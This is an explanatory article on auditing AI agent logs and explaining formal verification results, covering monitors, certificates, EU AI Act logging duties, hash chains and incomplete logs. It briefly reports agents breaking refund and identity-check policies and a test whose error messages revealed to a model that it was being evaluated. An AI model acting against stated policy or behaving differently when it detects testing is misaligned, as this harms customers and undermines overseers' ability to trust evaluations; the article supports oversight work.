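# Auditing AI logs and presenting formal verification results to non-experts

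## Logs, specifications and machine-checked verdicts

AI systems that answer customers, move money or write software leave records of what they did. Log auditing means examining those records, by eye or with a program, to find out whether a system behaved as it should. In formal verification, a method from logic and computer science, a person writes a requirement or a theorem in a language with exact rules, and a program works out whether it holds. The two overlap when a company writes a requirement for its AI system in such a language and has a program check the log against it. They also share the difficulty that most of the people who must act on the results did not build the system or write the requirement, and many could not follow the proof.

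### Records and their readers

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" to mean any record produced while an AI system runs. A log can contain users' messages, the model's answers and written-out reasoning, its calls to tools such as a payment service, the tools' responses, error codes, times and scores. A transcript is the part of a log that records, in order, one conversation or one run of an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop and decides for itself how to do a task).

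Nobody can read such material in bulk. The worked example in the same guide covers 1,247 transcripts of agents attempting security puzzles, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Auditors therefore use scanners, which are automated methods that search transcripts for a defined signal. The simplest scanners match text. To find out whether agents had refused their tasks, Dubois and colleagues searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but missed refusals that used other words. They then gave a language model definitions of four grades of refusal and had it read whole transcripts. This is also a scanner, but it is more flexible and less predictable than text matching.

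Much logging is meant to help engineers find faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these logs from audit records, whose readers have to reconstruct what the system did and under whose authority, possibly long afterwards and with only partial access to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) addresses the same need with the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, both during a run and after it.

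Those parties have different jobs. An operator keeps the system running and decides, often within minutes, whether to let it continue, pause it or pass a case to a person. A compliance officer decides whether a particular action broke a rule or a law, and whether anyone outside the organisation must be told. An auditor comes in later, from outside the team, and decides whether the records support the organisation's claims about itself. A manager decides whether to deploy the system, keep it or pay for changes, usually based on a page written by one of the others. That decision can be expensive. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

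Large organisations often separate these roles deliberately. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, in which one department develops and operates the AI system, a risk management department acts as a check on it, and internal audit independently examines both. Internal audit reports directly to the governing body, and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes how it might test compliance with known laws and standards or search more openly for new risks. Formal rules suit compliance testing because the requirements are known in advance. An open search relies more on scanners and on reading the logs, since it has no rule to start from.

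*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that one document can rarely serve everybody. A full trajectory may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may leave out the evidence someone would need to challenge a decision.

### A rule about refunds

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The shop's rule is that every refund must follow an identity check of the same customer within the previous 30 minutes. One morning's log has five entries:

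| Time | Entry | Verdict under the 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Identity check of Ana | |
| 09:10 | Refund to Ana of 40 | Passes: Ana's check was 10 minutes earlier |
| 09:12 | Refund to Ben of 60 | Fails: no check of Ben so far |
| 09:30 | Identity check of Ben | |
| 09:50 | Refund to Ana of 25 | Fails: Ana's last check was 50 minutes earlier |

The example is small but plausible. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a retail benchmark whose policy tells the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else, and to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, an agent looked up an order and disclosed its details without confirming the user's identity. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, even though the policy was in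 its instructions.

To have a program check such a rule, someone must first turn it into a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. Rules about the order and timing of events call for a temporal logic. Alamdari and colleagues use the best-known one, linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not": *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until*. That is enough for a rule such as not shipping a product until the payment has come in. It has no clock, though, so it cannot express 30 minutes directly. A richer relative, metric first-order temporal logic, has time windows as well as variables that can stand for any customer. *Maris* (2025), a system for controlling what groups of agents do with private data, uses it to demand a database query within the last 3,600 seconds before an agent sends outreach messages.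 The refund rule has the same shape:

`refund(c) IMPLIES ONCE[0,1800] check(c)`

The formula means that, at every moment in the log and for every customer *c*, if there is a refund to *c* now, then there was an identity check of *c* at some point in the last 1,800 seconds.

Now suppose the person who wrote the rule was working from a handbook that said "refunded customers must be identity-checked", and wrote this instead: each refunded customer has an identity check somewhere in the log. Ana has one at 09:00. Ben has one at 09:30, 18 minutes after the money left, but this wording doesn't require the check to come first, so all three refunds pass.

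The checking program is correct in both cases. It compares the log with the rule it is given, and the two rules give different results on this log. Only someone who knows what the shop wanted can say which rule it meant. Other slips in writing the rule can cause the same problem. If the rule keeps the 30 minutes but leaves out "of the same customer", all three refunds pass again, because Ben's refund falls within half an hour of Ana's check, and Ana's last refund within half an hour of Ben's.

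Specialists have to watch for the same problem. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) starts with a policy that requires a system that processes someone's data to notify that person within 30 days. It then gives a similar policy, which requires each notification to be followed by another within 30 days. The two formulas differ in one word, but a log with no notifications satisfies the second.

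### Monitors, counterexamples and certificates

A monitor is a program that checks a log against a temporal-logic rule and returns a verdict. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, contrasts this with model checking, which takes a mathematical model of a system and examines everything the model could do. A monitor checks only what the system has done so far. It therefore needs no model, which suits a company that rents its AI from someone else and cannot inspect its internals. However, a monitor sometimes has to return "undecided", especially when log entries are missing.

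The 30-minute rule depends only on earlier entries, so a live monitor can report a violation at 09:12, the moment Ben's refund appears. Under the badly written rule, a live monitor could never report one, because a check of Ben could still be added to the log. The verdict on his refund has to stay "undecided" until that check appears or someone closes the log. The operator would therefore get no alarm, and the auditor would still get a clean report. For stored logs, Alamdari and colleagues build a log auditor by running a monitor on the first entry, then on the first two, and so on, with one verdict per step.

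When the verdict is "violated", the program can produce a counterexample, a concrete sequence of events that breaks the specification. For Ana's second refund, the counterexample would be the check at 09:00 and the refund at 09:50, with no check of her between them. A compliance officer can compare that with the log in under a minute. The monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built records a fuller version, which they call a witness. It lists the steps that mattered, with their inputs and outputs and what remained of the rule after each.

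A favourable verdict is harder to inspect. An auditor can rerun the check on one morning's log, but a company may want to claim much more, for instance that no sequence of customer requests can make its software issue an unchecked refund. Programs called solvers can support such a claim by searching for a violating sequence and reporting that none exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that anyone can be shown a solution the solver finds, in this case a violating sequence, while the answer "there is none" leaves nothing to look at.

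A certificate is a machine-checkable object that justifies a verdict. A counterexample is one kind, and the other kind justifies the answer "none exists". Philipp gives a small example of the second, with two facts *x* and *y*, each true or false, and four demands: (1) *x* or *y*; (2) *x* or not *y*; (3) not *x* or *y*; (4) not *x* or not *y*. No choice of *x* and *y* meets all four, and the certificate shows this in two steps. First, if *x* were false, demand 1 would force *y* to be true and demand 2 would fail, so *x* must be true. Second, if *x* is true, demand 3 forces *y* to be true and demand 4 fails. Each step lists the demands it relies on, so the program that checks the certificate doesn't have to search and can be far smaller than the solver that found the answer.

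Real certificates are much longer and come in several forms. An inductive invariant, for example, is a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. A bounded proof covers all behaviour, but only up to a fixed number of steps. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), of J.P. Morgan's AI research group, write in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* that these certificates provide the evidence for regulatory assurance in finance, but that the auditors and compliance officers who must act on them find them opaque.

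### Proof assistants

For mathematical theorems, and for the most demanding claims about software, the certificate is a complete proof. People or AI systems write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), so that a machine can check every step. Proof assistants are large programs, but only a small part, the kernel, does the checking. It compares each step with the axioms and rules of the underlying logic, as Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*. Errors in the rest of the software do no harm, because the kernel will reject any bad proof that results.

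The kernel accepts a proof of a formal statement, which consists of the theorem as written in the proof assistant and every definition it uses. Avigad and colleagues note that a proof of *x* × *y* = *y* × *x* establishes nothing about multiplication if the symbol "×" stands for some other operation.

A formal proof can be far longer than the statement it proves. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a machine-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function takes the value zero. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, built it from source, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. The archive has 175,187 files, but the statement takes about a line, not counting the library definitions it depends on. A person can read that line and look up the definitions, but relies on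 the kernel to check the rest.

However, *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) notes that the kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses the informal claim. The kernel would accept a proof that the shop's software always obeys the badly written refund rule, just as it would accept a proof about the 30-minute rule.

### Three questions about any verdict

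The log may not match what happened. A colleague may have checked Ben's identity by telephone at 09:05 without anyone entering it, or the 09:30 entry may have come from Ben typing that he had already proved who he was. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user tells a shopping agent that he consented to marketing yesterday. The system treats the message as text and records consent only when it comes through the application's own consent mechanism. Someone has to decide what counts as an event before any rule can run. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's final verdicts are correct, but the proof assumes that whatever turned messages into events made no errors.

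Solvers and checkers can have bugs of their own. Philipp found five solvers that could wrongly report "none exists", and soundness defects in three proof checkers. One version of his own checker had passed formal verification but still printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate, because two exit commands were swapped. A common safeguard is to do the check twice and compare the results. Kahani and colleagues wrote one privacy policy as a program that runs alongside the agent, as a file that an outside auditor can run on stored records, and as formulas in temporal logic. The running program agreed with the formulas on all 400 logs in one comparison, and with the auditor's file on all 720 in another. This is good evidence that the three versions express the same policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is the right one.

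*Does the result mean what its reader thinks it means?* The badly written refund rule fails this test even if the log and the checker are both flawless. In Philipp's project, AI agents write all the code and proofs. A human reviews each specification before the system locks it against changes, but Philipp concedes that "a wrong specification can be frozen". A reader can also misread a result even when the rule is well written. When a monitor reports "no violations", the result covers only the stretch of log it checked. A manager who takes it as a guarantee about next week is mistaking it for a model-checking result.

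For proofs, Schiller similarly distinguishes whether a theorem follows in the formal theory, whether the checking software is sound, and whether the statement is faithful to the intended claim. He doesn't need a question about records, because a theorem in pure mathematics doesn't depend on a log. When the claim is about an AI agent, the record is often the least reliable part of the evidence.

The evidence on these questions falls into four groups. The first is theory, which sets limits that no experiment can remove. It covers what a log must contain, what follows from an incomplete one, and how far a checked proof can establish its own meaning. The second is technical tests of programs, such as scoring a scanner against ground-truth labels (classifications from careful human readers or direct measurement) or testing whether a plain-language explanation stays within what its certificate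 supports. The third is experiments in which people read specifications and verdicts and researchers record what they understood. The fourth is evidence from use, such as audits of working agents, commercial products, certification and AI-generated proofs. A scanner can score well on labelled transcripts and still produce reports that managers misread, and a failure in the field shows that something can go wrong but not how often it does.

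## What laws, standards and evaluators require a log to contain

The shop's five-line log was enough to check a rule about refunds only because the example assumed that Ana and Ben passed their identity checks, that the payments went through, and that "Ana" was the same person all morning. An auditor of a real system has to find such facts in the log, and they will be there only if someone made the system record them. The European Union legally requires logging for some AI systems, and standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules. Researchers who test AI agents have also published their own description of a complete log, which includes more than the law or the draft standards require.

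### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product covered by Annex I, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification. The shop's refund agent would probably fit neither category, so these duties would not apply to it.

The EU AI Act's main logging provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. For most of these systems, the Act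 does not specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out in its guidance on record-keeping.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist. Here the log must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input data;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
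- the identity of the people who verified the results.

An investigator could use these minimum fields to work out who verified a particular match and which watchlist it came from, but not to estimate how often the system is wrong. A log that holds only the minimum does not record when the system failed to recognise a wanted person. It also omits the number of faces searched, which is needed to turn a count of false matches into a rate, and what the person who verified each result decided.

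Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the retention rule for providers, who must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the company BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes. Those notes, which the company marks as unfinished, misstate what logs must contain in two ways. They present the four biometric items as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, and they change input data for which a search led to a match into input data that led to a search. An engineer who followed them would store the input for every search instead of only for the few that end in a match.

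These articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of the three logging articles. Systems already on the market by the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

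The same regulation allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to order companies it supervises to retain any data and documents it needs for an assessment. Its inspectors may copy records and ask staff to explain them. A retention order can prevent a log from being deleted, but it doesn't help if the system never recorded the information inspectors need.

### Two unfinished standards

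Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

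Two draft standards deal with logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation and that the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, groups the events that trigger logging by whether they come from normal operation (such as a software error or a user's request), automated monitoring (such as a suspected attack) or human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what an entry should contain. It should record an error's code, message, severity and context, and what the system did next, including retries, fallbacks and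 escalation to a person. Entries also need time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The ISO/IEC draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed one. Its introduction acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, enough of how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also counts as an event an expected change that does *not* occur. That suits the refund rule, because the failure at 09:12 was a missing check, but a system can log an absence only if someone has first written down what to expect. Where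 harm could be irreversible, the draft would require providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take far longer than six months.

### The evaluators' account of an agent log

A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, usually reports only whether an agent passed. People who test agents read logs to learn how it passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log of one run into inputs, execution and outputs.

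The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted: the task and its constraints, any system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and the configuration of the scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools and determines when it must stop. The execution is a loop. At each step the model produces text, often with reasoning, and usually calls a tool, whose result or error message goes into the next step. The loop continues until the agent finishes or hits a limit. The outputs are the final submission and its grading.

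Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision. A grader may be a set of software tests or another language model, and it can be wrong. In one case they cite, a scoring bug led evaluators to underestimate a model by 16%. Without the grader's record, a reader would see a failed task and blame the agent.

A customer-service agent has the same parts, except that the shop's monitor replaces the grader. Article 12 names purposes and leaves the provider to work out which events serve them, while the evaluators list whatever could have influenced the result. It is easier to check a log against their list, but the list is longer, and the resulting log costs more to store and contains a lot of text written by other people.

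### What goes wrong when an item is missing

A fuller entry for Ben's refund might look like this:

```
run 118, entry 3     2026-12-01 09:12:04.310 UTC
customer    c-2041
request     refund 60.00 (call t-77)
result      t-77 accepted by payment service, 09:12:05.120
errors      none, first attempt
versions    model M-3, instructions v14, refund tool 2.1
approval    none, agent acted alone
```

**Instructions.** A compliance officer who receives this case will want to know whether anyone had told the agent about the 30-minute rule. The label "Instructions v14" helps her only if the shop has kept the text of version 14. Without it, she cannot distinguish an agent that ignored the rule from one that never received it, and the two problems have different remedies. The text also has to be complete. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can be difficult, because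 its context comes partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model. They add that the execution loop may be enough to study what an agent is capable of, but deciding whether it cheated also requires the full instructions and constraints.

**Identifiers.** The rule requires a check of the *same* customer. If the identity service records Ana by email address and the payment service records her by card number, nobody can tell whether the 09:00 check covers the 09:10 refund. Each call needs an identifier too. If an agent sends two refund requests at nearly the same moment and one fails, only a call number shows which one failed.

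**Times.** According to the log, Ben's check came 18 minutes after his refund. If different machines wrote the two entries and their clocks differed by 20 minutes, the check may have come first. Agents make this problem worse because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, some run sub-agents or parallel branches, whose entries can reach the log in a different order from the events. A sequence number from the system that performed the action gives further evidence of the order, but only for that system's own events.

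**Tool results.** A log that records requests without their results doesn't show what happened. "Identity check of Ana" could mean that Ana proved who she was, or that she tried and failed. Either would satisfy the simple form of the rule. "Refund to Ben of 60" might record only the agent's request, leaving it unclear whether any money moved. Results can also explain behaviour. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This gave the model a sign that it was in a test, and researchers noticed only later.

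**Errors.** If the payment service had timed out at 09:10 and the agent had tried again, an auditor would need to know whether Ana received 40 or 80. The retry details that the international draft asks for would settle this, as would records of failed runs, which analysts often discard. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before the analysis, which is reasonable when comparing test scores. But a run that crashed just after issuing a refund may be the most important one for a payments auditor to examine.

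**Versions.** A log needs to record which version of the model ran. If the shop changed its model at 09:40, the faults at 09:12 and 09:50 came from two different systems, and replacing either model might not have prevented both. The traceability that CEN describes requires this record, since no one can compare a system with the version on the market without knowing which version ran. The log also needs the version of the monitor's rule, because a "passes" entry is of little use if it might have come from the badly written refund rule.

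**People.** *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what to whom, or from oversight that nobody exercised. If a supervisor approved Ana's last refund by telephone and nobody recorded the approval, the shop's log can show that the agent issued the refund, but not whose decision it was.

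**A common format.** The shop may record all these items, but in three systems that call the same action "check", "verify_user" and "KYC_OK". Someone must then write a translation before a monitor can run, and mistakes in the translation can make the verdict wrong. A second shop with different names needs its own translation, so an auditor can't easily compare how many unchecked refunds the two shops issue.

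OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, has conventions for generative AI that address this. They set standard names for fields such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool call's identifier, and they link each operation to the run it belongs to. In the 2025 versions, recording the text of instructions and messages was optional and off by default, because the text may be sensitive. A company that adopted the format and kept this default could still be unable to answer the compliance officer's question about instructions.

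Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, keeps a fuller log, which contains a test's settings, messages, tool calls and scores. Dubois and colleagues recommend such frameworks because their logs can be searched as soon as a run ends. However, the format is meant for evaluations, which usually involve no real customers to protect.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

All this assumes that nobody has edited the log. Article 12 doesn't require protection against editing, although the European draft standard has a clause on log protection. The usual way to detect edits relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code.

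In a hash chain, each entry's code also covers the code before it. Writing H for the hash function, the shop's log gives:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1 + entry 2)
h3 = H(h2 + entry 3)
h4 = H(h3 + entry 4)
h5 = H(h4 + entry 5)
```

Suppose an employee wants to hide the unchecked refund at 09:12 and changes "Ben" to "Ana" in entry 3. The refund then passes, because Ana's check was 12 minutes earlier. But when an auditor recalculates the chain, the third code no longer matches the stored h3, and the fourth and fifth codes don't match their stored values either. The auditor then knows that someone changed the log and that the first mismatch is at entry 3.

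A careful forger would recalculate h3, h4 and h5 and store the new codes, which would make the false chain consistent. A copy of the original h5 held by someone else would expose the change, because the forger can't produce a false chain that ends in the same code. The shop could send its latest code to the auditor every evening. Edits made before that evening's code goes out would still escape detection, so sending codes more often would leave less time for tampering.

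A Merkle tree uses the same function in a different arrangement. The program hashes each of the five entries separately, giving codes *a* to *e*. It then combines *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, combines those two results, and combines the outcome with the unpaired *e*. The last code is the root, and it depends on every entry. If the employee changes Ben's entry, *c* changes, and so do the code for the pair *c* and *d*, the code above it, and the root.

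This lets the shop prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others. To confirm that Ben's refund was in the log, an auditor who holds the root needs only that entry and three codes: *d*, the combined code for *a* and *b*, and *e*. She recalculates the root from these and checks that it matches the one she holds. For a log of a million entries she would need about 20 codes, whereas checking an early entry in a simple chain could mean recalculating almost the whole chain. Each entry should also include a random number, because otherwise someone could guess "Refund to Ana of 40", hash the guess and see whether the result matches one of the codes.

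Neither method can show that a log is complete or that its entries are true. If the logging software was down at 09:20 when the agent issued a refund, the log will omit the refund and the hashes will still match. They will also match if an entry was false when it was recorded. CEN defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, but hashes show only that the log has not changed since someone outside received the code.

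Finding a missing event requires a second record from a source that the logging system doesn't control. The shop's three logged refunds add up to 125. If the bank statement shows 165, 40 left the account without a log entry. Identity checks are harder to verify this way, because a telephone call to Ben moves no money and may leave no independent record.

### Privacy, redaction and access

The log items that are useful to an auditor often expose customers' confidential information. Complete instructions may contain trade secrets, and tool results may contain addresses and medical details. The draft international standard therefore limits storage and sharing. According to VDE's summary, organisations should keep long term only what the law requires. They may give a third party access only if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store the data securely and delete them when it no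 longer needs them.

Redaction can also change a verdict. If a redaction tool replaced every name in the refund log with "customer", a monitor that treats "customer" as one person would pass all three refunds, as if the rule had left out "of the same customer". Giving each customer a consistent code, such as c-2041 for Ben, avoids this but protects Ben less well, since anyone who can link the code to him once can follow him through the whole log. Assigning new codes in each conversation is safer for Ben, but then the monitor can't match a check in one conversation to a refund in the next.

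Instead of removing data, a company can restrict who sees them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they report, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

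Arrangements like these let an outsider examine material the company would never publish. Everyone else sees only the report and has to rely on the assessor's judgement about the redacted material. It would help if reports marked each redaction and gave the reason for it, so that readers could at least see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

### From requirements to practice

Requirement documents are good evidence of what companies will have to record and of the gaps that would remain even with full compliance, such as the missing non-matches in the biometric list, but they are poor evidence of what companies record today. The European duties have not started, so there is no history of enforcement. A product that can record events may also fail to do so because a customer has configured it badly. There is some evidence of practice in testing. Kirgis and colleagues report that prominent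 public leaderboards for coding agents, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs along with scores. Logging in deployed systems is much harder to observe because it involves private customers and commercial secrets.

An auditor of a single company can learn a good deal by taking one refund from the bank statement and trying to trace it back through the payment service's response, the agent's request and the identity check to the instructions in force that day. Starting from the bank statement is important because an auditor who starts from the log and looks for matching payments will miss any refund the log left out.

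## What a rule checker can conclude from an incomplete log

A bank statement can show an auditor that entries are missing from a log. She can then use temporal logic to determine exactly what the remaining entries prove, though sometimes they aren't enough to establish whether a rule was broken.

### The refund rule, symbol by symbol

In the usual notation, the 30-minute rule reads:

`□ ∀c. ( refund(c) → ◆[0,1800] check(c) )`

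The box □ means "at every entry in the log", and ∀c means "for every customer *c*". The predicate refund(c) is true at an entry that records a refund for customer *c*, and check(c) is true at an entry that records a check for that customer. The arrow means "if ... then". The diamond ◆ means "at this entry or an earlier one", and the brackets limit how many seconds earlier, because otherwise a check from last year would satisfy the rule.

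Let τᵢ be the time of the *i*th entry in seconds. Then ◆[0,1800] check(c) is true at entry *i* exactly when check(c) is true at some entry *j*, no later than *i*, with 0 ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ 1800. For Ana's first refund, *j* = 1 works because the check came 600 seconds earlier. For her second refund, no *j* works because her only check came 3,000 seconds earlier.

A live monitor doesn't have to search the whole log each time. It can store each customer's latest check and delete it once it is more than 1,800 seconds old:

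| Time | Event | Age of the customer's stored check | Verdict | Stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | check(Ana) | | | Ana 09:00 |
| 09:10 | refund(Ana) | 600 seconds | Passes | Ana 09:00 |
| 09:12 | refund(Ben) | None stored | Violation | Ana 09:00 |
| 09:30 | check(Ben) | | | Ana 09:00, Ben 09:30 |
| 09:50 | refund(Ana) | None stored | Violation | Ben 09:30 |

The monitor stores only one time for each customer the shop checked in the last half hour, however long the log grows. If the rule also required a check to be at least five minutes old, written ◆[300,1800], a customer's latest check might be too recent to count while an earlier one still qualified, so the monitor would have to store both. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, by Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, describes the trade-off. Monitors that store summaries like this save time and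 memory but can't handle every policy, while an offline audit searches the log by brute force.

In *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu present a program that checks events as they happen or reads a stored log, and reports every violation. Given the violation pattern `refund(c) AND NOT ONCE[0,1800] check(c)`, MonPoly returns the matching customers, Ben at 09:12 and Ana at 09:50. The pattern needs `refund(c)` because `NOT ONCE check(c)` alone would match every possible customer whom the shop had not checked, and no program could list them all.

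### Rules that no finite log can settle

The refund rule is a *safety* property. If the shop breaks it, the log up to that moment proves the violation, and nothing later can undo it. But a log that is still growing can never prove that the shop obeys the rule, because the next refund might break it. A rule such as "an outside auditor inspects the system at least once" is a *co-safety* property. A growing log can confirm that this rule was met, because one inspection satisfies it permanently, but can never prove a violation, because the inspection may still happen.

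For some rules, a finite log can show neither a violation nor success. One example is the *liveness* property "The shop eventually answers every complaint." The monitor can't report a violation, because an unanswered complaint may still be answered later. It can't report success either, since another complaint may arrive and stay unanswered. For some other rules, whether a log can settle them depends on what has already happened. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an event must occur either at the second step or infinitely often. The log shows that this rule is satisfied if the event occurs at the second step, but otherwise no finite log can settle it.

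A deadline changes this. Suppose the shop must answer every complaint within 24 hours, and Ana complains at 10:00 on Monday. If the log ends at 15:00 that day without an answer, "satisfied" and "violated" would both be wrong, so the monitor needs a third verdict, "unknown". An answer at 16:00 would change the verdict to "satisfied". If none has come by 10:00 on Tuesday, the verdict becomes "violated", and an answer on Wednesday doesn't change it. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) proves that once one of its monitors reaches "satisfied" or "violated", neither new events nor the passage of time can change that verdict. In practice, such a monitor also needs a regular clock signal. If it ran only when a new entry arrived, it wouldn't report a missed deadline until the next entry, which could be hours later.

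### A ten-minute gap

Now suppose someone removes the shop's records from 09:35 to 09:45, or the logging software was down during that time. None of the five entries falls in those ten minutes, so the log looks the same, but the correct verdict on Ana's 09:50 refund changes from "violation" to "unknown".

This is because ◆ works like a long "or": there was a check at this moment, or at the one before, and so on back to the start of the window. An "or" is true if any part is true, false only if every part is false, and otherwise unknown. The surviving records contain no check of Ana in the window for this refund, 09:20 to 09:50, but the shop may have checked her at 09:40.

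The other two verdicts don't change. Ana's first refund still passes because her 09:00 check is in the log. Ben's refund still fails because its window, from 08:42 to 09:12, closed before the gap began. This assumes that the log covers the 18 minutes before its first entry. If the auditor had received an extract starting at 09:00, Ben's refund would be unknown too.

Under the refund rule, the checker reports a pass when it finds the required entry and a violation when it doesn't. A prohibition works the other way. If the rule were "no refund after a fraud alert", an alert followed by a refund would prove a violation even if other entries were missing, but a gap in the log would cast doubt on the passes. An auditor who knows which kind of rule she is checking can tell which verdicts depend on a complete log.

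A monitor can allow for a gap in the log only if something indicates the gap, such as an outage report or a jump in sequence numbers. Otherwise the monitor will treat "no entry" as "no event" and report that the shop made an unchecked refund. Entries that arrive late cause a similar problem. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) presents a monitor for this case and proves it sound (its verdicts are correct) and observationally complete (it gives every verdict that the entries received so far can justify).

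### The remaining policy

"Unknown" alone is of little use to a compliance officer, who needs to know what to find out next. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, designed an algorithm called *reduce* that takes a log and a policy and returns a smaller policy, with only the conditions that the log leaves open. It allows for four kinds of incompleteness:

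- **Subjective:** the condition needs human judgement, such as whether a refund had a good reason.
- **Future:** the event may still happen, like the answer to Ana's complaint.
- **Spatial:** the information exists, but in another system, such as a separate identity service.
- **Past:** the log may omit moments that mattered, as in the ten-minute gap.

Suppose the shop requires each refund to have both a recent check and a good reason. The algorithm first finds every refund in the log. For each one, it replaces the conditions that the log settles with "true" or "false" and leaves the others as they are. Simple rules then shorten the result: "true and X" becomes X, and "false and X" becomes false. With the gap in the log, this leaves:

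| Refund | What the log settles | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10, Ana, 40 | The shop checked her in time | Did the refund have a good reason? |
| 09:12, Ben, 60 | The shop had not checked him | Nothing: a good reason would not help |
| 09:50, Ana, 25 | The surviving records contain no recent check | Did the shop check her between 09:35 and 09:45, and did the refund have a good reason? |

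The algorithm also keeps a copy of the rule for refunds not yet in the log. Strictly, Ben's refund makes the whole policy false, so the simplification would delete the questions about Ana. An auditor who wants the full table should run the algorithm on each refund separately.

Garg and colleagues prove that each run of the algorithm finishes and that the remaining policy contains no condition that could already be decided from the log. They also prove that the remaining policy gives the same result as the original, whatever is later added to the log. The auditor can therefore use the shorter policy in place of the original.

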